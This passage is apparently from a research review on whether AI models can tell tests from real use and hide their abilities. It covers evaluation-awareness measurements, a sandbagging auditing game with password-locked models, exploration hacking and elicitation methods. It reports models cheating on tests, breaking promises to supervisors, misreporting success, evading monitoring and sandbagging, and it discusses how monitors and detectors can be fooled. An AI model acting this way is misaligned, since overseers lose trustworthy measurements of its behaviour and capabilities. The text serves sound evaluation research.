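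The advantage is about 0.95 for the standard tests and about 0.003 for the simulated conversations. The second difference is in the wrong direction, because GPT-5.2 labeled real conversations as tests slightly more often than it did simulated ones.

The standard tests do just as badly if we ask how easily a model could act on its guesses without being caught. GPT-5.2 mistook about one in 10,000 scheming tests for real use, and it correctly identified about 95% of the real conversations. A model that misbehaved whenever it judged a conversation to be real would have about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 such tests, and would then misbehave in nearly all its real work.

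GPT-5.2 gave these verdicts when asked, but in its own reasoning it mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of the reward-hacking tests. Counting such remarks can therefore badly understate what a model is able to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that the verdicts relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

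Newer models show more signs of being aware that they are being tested, although developers measure this differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report it published with the model in November 2026, uses a white-box method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

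The rise is substantial, but 43% can't be converted into an advantage, because all the transcripts come from tests. The figure also doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, which is cheema's main complaint.

Other developers' models show the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The finding comes from Neo Research and covers models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026). A model that recognizes a capability test can also use that knowledge to get a false pass. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model worked out which web-search benchmark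 it was taking and decrypted the answers.

There is much less evidence about whether models can tell when they are in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for reasoning about grading or oversight in real traffic and confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. In the confirmed cases, no model showed that it knew it was in real use. This is mildly reassuring about the models of early 2026, but the search could find only reasoning that a model wrote down. In one of their test scenarios, which tempts a model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They don't yet know whether o3's motives had improved or it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

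### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

Early experiments of this kind suggested that awareness made models look better than they were. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, reported that covert misbehaviour rose when researchers removed signs of awareness and fell when they added them. He also said that when Anthropic weakened features in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that represent fake or suspicious content, the model remarked on tests less often and misbehaved more.

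*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports the effect of adding one line to a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task and only one of the prompt changes tried in an earlier post. Across the whole set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of attempts, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. This lower rate may not reflect honesty, since Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task whose grader happened to be exploitable.

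*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a broader comparison at OpenAI, suggests a different conclusion. It studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models handled these moments worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for a test.

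The two results conflict less than they seem to. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also revealed what the benchmark measures, which may be why the behaviour changed. The experiments also used different models. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look better.

Other evidence supports the view that a model's beliefs about its grader matter more than the mere fact of being tested. To change what o3 believed its grader rewarded, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of it on documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that OpenAI's leaders value honesty but the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other learned the reverse. The model then promised a supervisor not to edit a file, although it had to edit that file to finish the task. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and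 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, according to *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost).

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a similar dependence on incentives during o3's training. In one version of a quiz, the model reads that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. Its reasoning about evaluation increased markedly in this version as training went on, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. A study that measures awareness in only one version can therefore get a rate that doesn't apply to the other.

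### What better tests can do

Analysts of malicious software have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They run suspicious programs on an isolated machine, but some malware checks for signs of isolation, such as a mouse that never moves. If it finds them, it does nothing. Analysts respond by making the machine look used. This doesn't help against malware that stays inactive until it detects one particular victim's computer. To catch that kind, analysts have to reproduce the victim's setup, try many different setups, or monitor computers in daily use. AI evaluators have roughly the same options.

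The most common approach is to make tests look real. Ivanov reports that his LURE alignment tests were indistinguishable from production data. He considers it acceptable for models to start suspecting tests during real use, as long as they can't tell the two apart. Such suspicion would help, because it makes a model less sure that a real situation is real. But designers can copy only the features of real use that they know about and can fake.

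Tests drawn from real traffic resemble real use more closely. If 1% of conversations are unmistakably real, about 1% of a random sample will be too, and the evaluator doesn't have to know what marks them as real. Williams and colleagues used their simulated conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways after release. Across several releases, the rates of 13 kinds of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 right. The predicted rates were less reliable. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as if it had done a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted.

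This method has gaps that a strategic model could use. The sample left out business customers, API use and every conversation with an attached file. If no other test included attachments, an attachment would be a sure sign of real use. The method can also miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

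Agents are harder to simulate because they act on the outside world, where an unreleased model could do real damage. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the results of the agent's commands. They then gave a detector pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had a copy of the original code, the original transcript, records of past commands and read-only access to network services, the detector picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the detector was one model with one set of instructions, and another might notice something it missed.

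An evaluator can measure how much a model's behaviour depends on a given cue by varying the conditions of the test. For example, the evaluator can run the same task with and without a stated purpose, or reverse the consequences of a high score. If the behaviour stays the same, it matters less whether the model recognised the test. However, this method covers only cues that the evaluator can add or remove.

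White-box checks can reveal that a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so, and evaluators can suppress that awareness to see what changes, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. But making a model less suspicious is different from making it certain that a situation is real. Researchers would probably need examples from real use to find the internal activity that goes with such certainty.

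Developers could also limit what models know about tests. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of specific evaluations, training environments and oversight methods from models' training text. Nobody has yet shown how well this works. It might make tests harder to identify, but a model could still recognise real use from the inputs it receives.

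### What would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be the share of real situations that a model can recognise as real while mistaking almost no tests for real use. How rare these mistakes must be depends on the number of tests. If the model mistakes a share t of tests for real use and misbehaves in those, it passes all m tests with probability (1 − t)ᵐ. With 1,000 tests, that is about 90% for t = 1/10,000 but less than 0.005% for t = 1/100. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference. Suppose one model recognises 10% of real situations and never mistakes a test for real use, while another classifies 55% of real situations and 45% of tests as real. Both have an advantage of 0.1 (the share of real situations classified as real minus the share of tests classified as real), but only the first could safely act on its guesses.

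Measuring how well a model tells tests from real use would take a large sample. To be 95% confident that a model misjudges fewer than one test in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tests without a mistake. To show with the same confidence that it recognises fewer than one real situation in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 real transcripts in which it recognises none as real.

Asking the model whether it is being tested would not be enough, since it might not try to answer correctly or might hide what it knows. A stronger method would train a detector on labelled transcripts from tests and real use, give it access to the model's internal activity, and then try it on new transcripts. Even this would give only a lower limit on how well the model can tell the two apart, because a better detector might exist.

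The evaluator would also need to compare behaviour after release. She could sort real transcripts by how certain the detector is that they are real, and check whether misconduct is more common among those it is most certain about. Zhang (2026) measured misconduct in real use in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. If the detector were sure that 1% of those sessions, or 86, were real, the evaluator would expect about two cases of each kind among them by chance, and ten of either kind would be a strong warning.

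Developers already have much of the data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation and monitoring of internal use among the company's methods, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits. Outsiders are getting some access too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, partly to look for models trying to subvert their oversight during internal use.

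*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that every measure of evaluation awareness, including white-box probes, must be validated with data from deployment. A developer can get these data for ordinary conversations from earlier models or a limited release, but they are hardest to get for situations where misconduct would do the most damage. A new model may have abilities and permissions that no earlier model had, and no sample will include the first real situation in which it could use them to cause serious harm.

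## Can a test put an upper limit on what a model can do?

A developer could avoid some of these problems by showing that a model cannot cause serious harm. If the model can't break into a bank's computers, it matters much less whether it recognises its first real chance to try.

Inability is harder to show than ability. A model that finds a hidden flag by the intended attack can carry out that attack, but a failure could be due to a lack of skill, a poor prompt, the wrong tools, bad luck or the model holding back. As long as nothing has fooled the grader, a score is a lower limit on what the model can do. It is an upper limit only if the model could not have done better. Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* states that an evaluator who gives the model a set of tasks without training it for them has to assume that the model isn't gaming the evaluation.

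### What an upper limit means

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability as an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure could be the number of backdoors a coding model inserts into its developer's software each month. The developer builds test tasks that resemble the real ones, gets the model to do its best on them, and extrapolates from the result to actual use.

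The real figure could exceed the test result if users are better than the evaluators at eliciting the model's capabilities. Redwood Research considers it fairly easy to judge whether they are when conditions are fixed. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it represents. But no red team can represent everyone who will ever improve a model with published weights. The limit therefore holds only for a stated period and set of tools, and the developer has to repeat the test as methods improve. The developer can respond to a worse result if the weights are still on its own servers.

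The real figure could also be higher because the model held back in the test, which is how it wins the hidden-ability game. Elicitation is meant to prevent this, and each method relies on different assumptions.

### What prompting and training assume

Developers often prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with every request. This training can remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because the reluctance also shows up during training. But the training may not affect a model that holds back only on the few tasks that matter most.

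The developer then needs another reason to believe that the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can work out how to sandbag, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it fails easy problems while solving hard ones. When Redwood wrote this analysis, it thought that models could barely do the reasoning needed to sandbag, but that is no longer a safe assumption. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they know enough about their situation. The other two checks work best for familiar skills. Nobody knows how good a model should be at skills like controlling its internal activity to fool a detector, so a low score there wouldn't look odd.

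Training the model on the task itself is a stronger method, but it can remove sandbagging only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other AI systems, there is a 50% chance that this task is among the test tasks, in which case training would not remove the sandbagging.

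**Training on examples** shows the model correct solutions and adjusts it to produce similar ones. It assumes that someone can supply solutions as good as the model's own best work. Even correct human solutions may fall short of this, because models often work differently. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that imitated the humans might do worse. A model might also notice that it didn't write the text it is training on, imitate that text, and go back to sandbagging when it writes its own. As a possible remedy, Redwood Research describes inserting human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model can't tell which words are its own.

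**Training on a reward** needs no examples. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version, the training signal for each attempt is

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of eight attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt gets a signal of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight earn 0, the model has no difference to learn from. This method therefore assumes that the model sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a training run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of containing a success. A model is "exploration hacking" if it deliberately avoids successful attempts in order to influence its training.

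Jang and colleagues trained models to do this. One model normally passed about 65% of the tests on a set of programming tasks, but only about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reward training barely changed the lower figure. Training on examples raised it to the model's normal level within about 100 steps, although the examples came from a smaller model. Overseers could also tell a model which approach to try and check that it tries it, but only if they can think of the approach themselves.

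### Abilities without a good training signal

Both kinds of training depend on someone who can recognise or produce good work. For programming puzzles, that is easy. Redwood Research lists several abilities for which it may be impossible:

- **Work beyond human skill.** If graders can't tell a model's best work from its second best, training may teach it to exploit their mistakes instead.
- **Unusual advantages.** A model might recognise the owner of an anonymous account by writing style and use this to convince a monitor that it isn't in a test. A person who is testing the model in a hurry is unlikely to think of that.
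- **Tasks with too many possible strategies.** There are countless ways to hide a message in ordinary text, and nobody may guess which ones a particular model is good at.
- **Learning over long periods.** A model might be able to learn on the job for a month because it learned to do so over days. If developers can't train it directly on month-long tasks, they can't train away sandbagging on them either.

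Safety work often has the same problem. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that security reviews and alignment research have no answer key, so a human reviewer or a weaker model usually judges them.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested whether a weaker supervisor can train a model to stop sandbagging on mathematics, science and programming problems. Training on examples from the supervisor stopped the sandbagging, and reward training then raised the model's performance to its full ability. Reward training alone almost always led to reward hacking, and examples alone were not enough when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. The combination failed if the model could tell training from deployment, because it could then perform well in training and sandbag afterwards.

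This is encouraging for tasks that people can only partly check. But The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* notes that the tasks tested were short and had a single step. A long research project gives a model many more chances to do slightly worse, for example by reading the wrong data file.

### An auditing game with planted sandbaggers

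The most detailed test of these methods is the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, in which one team hid models' abilities behind passwords and another tried to find the sandbagging models. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI ran the study, with a referee and three or four people on each team.

They played twice, with five new models each time. In a 40-hour trial game with simple models, the detectors caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. The final game was much harder. The model makers trained two large models to imitate a smaller, weaker one, so that their wrong answers would look like honest mistakes. They also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the detectors.

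To win, the detectors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for the three honest models, with clear evidence for each accusation. They gave one set of answers before they were allowed to train the models and another set afterwards:

| Model | What it did | First answer (no training allowed) | Second answer (training allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
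| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks, and overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of a small model, padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

Only Oak's figure was right in the first set of answers, and only Cedar's and Maple's were right in the second. The detectors probably exaggerated their confidence because the rules rewarded it, but they had clearly lost. In their first report they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

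**Black-box methods** did worst. The detectors could compare each model with a small one that they knew to be honest. They and their AI assistants read transcripts for suspicious mistakes and found none in Cedar but plenty in the honest models. An AI reviewer accused Baobab partly because its accuracy on a science test was almost exactly 50%, which looked deliberate. Yew drew suspicion because it repeated commands that had already failed. It was a weak model, but the padding made it look bigger. Prompting was no more reliable. Oak improved by eight points on hacking tasks with a different prompt, but Cedar gained less from new prompts than some honest models did. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores.

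The detectors got better clues from **internal methods**, but didn't trust them. They trained probes to recognise the activity that appears when a model pretends to be dishonest. The probes' readings were clearly higher for Cedar on many tasks. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, as the model makers had hoped, and this cast suspicion on Baobab. After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which might disrupt sandbagging more than real skill. Scores rose by about 9% on average where models were sandbagging and about 4% where they weren't. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

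**Training on examples** worked best. The detectors took a single correct solution from a stronger model, trained the model under test on it repeatedly and kept the version that scored highest. On every task where Cedar had sandbagged, this raised its score by roughly the amount it had hidden. The detectors ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking tasks, but training later raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. They didn't get to train Yew, so its figure stayed at 95%. Later analysis suggests that training would have made them less suspicious of it.

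Cedar sandbagged broadly, and one example solution to a science problem raised its hacking score by 17 points. For Oak, the example had to come from the task being tested, because examples from other tasks did almost nothing. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either.

Even the best method produced false alarms. Training on a single example raised Baobab's science score by ten points, although Baobab was not sandbagging. The researchers therefore recommend training models on the kind of task being tested, to remove any sandbagging whether or not they can detect it. The AI Security Institute still thinks detection matters, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. Detection has practical limits as well as the theoretical limits on finding hidden triggers. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and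 colleagues, 2026) found that a detector that catches a fixed form of sandbagging can fail once the model's trainer adapts to it.

In an earlier study, *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid models' abilities behind passwords and used a second method that made some of them harder to recover. Prompting revealed the hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, which require the model to write a whole solution, only training revealed the better-protected abilities.

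Steering, which means changing the model's internal activity while it works, failed in that study. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities (2026)* reports that, on password-locked models, a more precise form of steering did as well as training. A failed attempt at elicitation may therefore reflect a weak method, so the evaluator should try more than one.

### Why planted sandbagging is an imperfect stand-in

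A password lets researchers check that a model has an ability, which they can't do when a model sandbags on its own. But a planted habit of sandbagging may be easier to remove than a strategy the model developed itself. Cedar learned to imitate a weaker model and had no reason to resist being trained to stop. A model with a reason to hide its ability might notice the training and adapt.

In another way, planted sandbagging may be harder to catch. Cedar didn't have to decide when or how to hold back, so its written reasoning contained no plan to discover. A model that sandbags on its own might have to think these things through, and a monitor could read its reasoning. Detection can also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. Jang and colleagues detected their models both by adding noise to the weights and by having another model read the answers, methods that had failed or given unclear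 results with Cedar.

*Propensities Please (2026)* describes an experiment in which the model comes closer to having a motive to sandbag. The researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions with a note that a high score would count as a sign of dangerous ability. They then trained it on synthetic documents to make it believe that such scores bring penalties, and the share of questions on which it sandbagged rose from 43% to 96%. The researchers still supplied the belief, but the result shows that what a model believes about the consequences of a score can make it sandbag much more often.

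There is little evidence of sandbagging in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances. This result makes clumsy or openly planned sandbagging less likely, but Cedar's transcripts also showed no signs of sandbagging.

A multiple-choice score far below chance is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score near chance doesn't rule it out. Psychologists give multiple-choice questions to patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting ten or fewer. A patient who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness (2026)* tried this test on small language models that were told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead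 of avoiding the right answers, so the test didn't expose them.

### When training creates the ability

If a model improves after training, it may have been hiding the ability, or it may have learned it from the training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training (2026)* emphasises that the improvement alone doesn't show which.

In one case from the auditing game, training clearly taught the models something new. After training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most models, including honest ones, scored close to 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves from that game.

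The result for Oak is less clear. Training raised its hacking score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points might come from something Oak learned from the example, such as how to use the tools properly. They might also reflect ability that the password didn't bring out. A model can underperform for reasons other than sandbagging, so the password score is only a lower limit. Some of the gain could also be luck, since the detectors' method keeps whichever version scores highest on the test.

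When setting an upper limit on what a model can do, overestimating is safer than underestimating. If a model still fails a task after training that could have taught it the task, the evaluator has a stronger case that the model can't do it. But this training may also make a harmless model look dangerous. How much that matters depends on what access users have. If they can train the model themselves, an ability it learns from one example is a risk whether or not it had the ability before. If they can only send prompts, the evaluator needs to know how much of the ability came from her training.

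One way to estimate this is to measure how much information the model takes from the training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the model's loss on an example, which is the number of bits it takes to record the right answer given the model's predictions. A surprising answer takes more bits. They add up

(loss on example *i* just before training on it) − (loss on new examples after all the training)

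over all *n* examples in the training set.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. At first it gives each option equal probability, for a loss of 2 bits per question, and after training its loss is 0.2. If the loss drops to 0.2 right after the first question, the total loss above that final level is 1.8 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 100 questions, the total is about 90 bits. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but in the first case the model probably had the ability already and needed only a hint about what to do.

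Experiments support the idea. According to *Bits That Count*, revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a similar level, and sometimes a single example is enough. Donoway and colleagues report that a model first taught a skill such as multiplication later needed 10 to 100 times less information to do a task that used the skill.

An evaluator could also change only a few of the model's parameters, which leaves little room for new knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between an untrained model and a fully trained one.

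Neither measure is safe against a strategic model yet. If a model could slow down its own learning, an ability it already had would look newly learned. The evaluator can use these measures to interpret a gain, but she shouldn't subtract the part of the gain that looks taught from her upper limit.

### Evidence that would justify a limit

An evaluator who wants to treat a low score as an upper limit should first train the model on tasks of the same kind as the test, using both examples and rewards, until its score stops rising. She needs examples or graders good enough to bring out work at the level she wants to rule out. She also has to show that the model can't perform well in training and sandbag again later, which requires training tasks that the model can't distinguish from the test or real use.

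She then has to show that her method works on models with known hidden abilities. These models should hide their abilities in different ways, and some should adapt to her method. The people who apply the method should not know which models are sandbagging. If the method recovers the abilities of 59 out of 59 such models, she can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than 5% of models of that type. The final auditing game had only two sandbaggers, both built from the same original model. At the same confidence level, two successes out of two are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

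The limit also needs a margin for error. Suppose a model solves 20% of 400 tasks after training, and the method never fell more than five points short of a planted ability. Sampling error adds about three points at 95% confidence, so a reasonable limit is about 28%. This would support a claim that the model is below a danger threshold of 50%. A score of 45% would not support that claim, because adding the margins would put the limit above 50%.

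When an ability has no good training signal, the evaluator may be able to test a necessary part of it instead. If a month-long attack requires finding a certain kind of software flaw, and the model can't find one even after thorough training, she has reason to think it can't carry out the attack. But she also has to be sure that no other route exists and that the model can't get the missing part from a tool or another model. If she can't show this, a low score on the whole task doesn't justify relaxing the safeguards.
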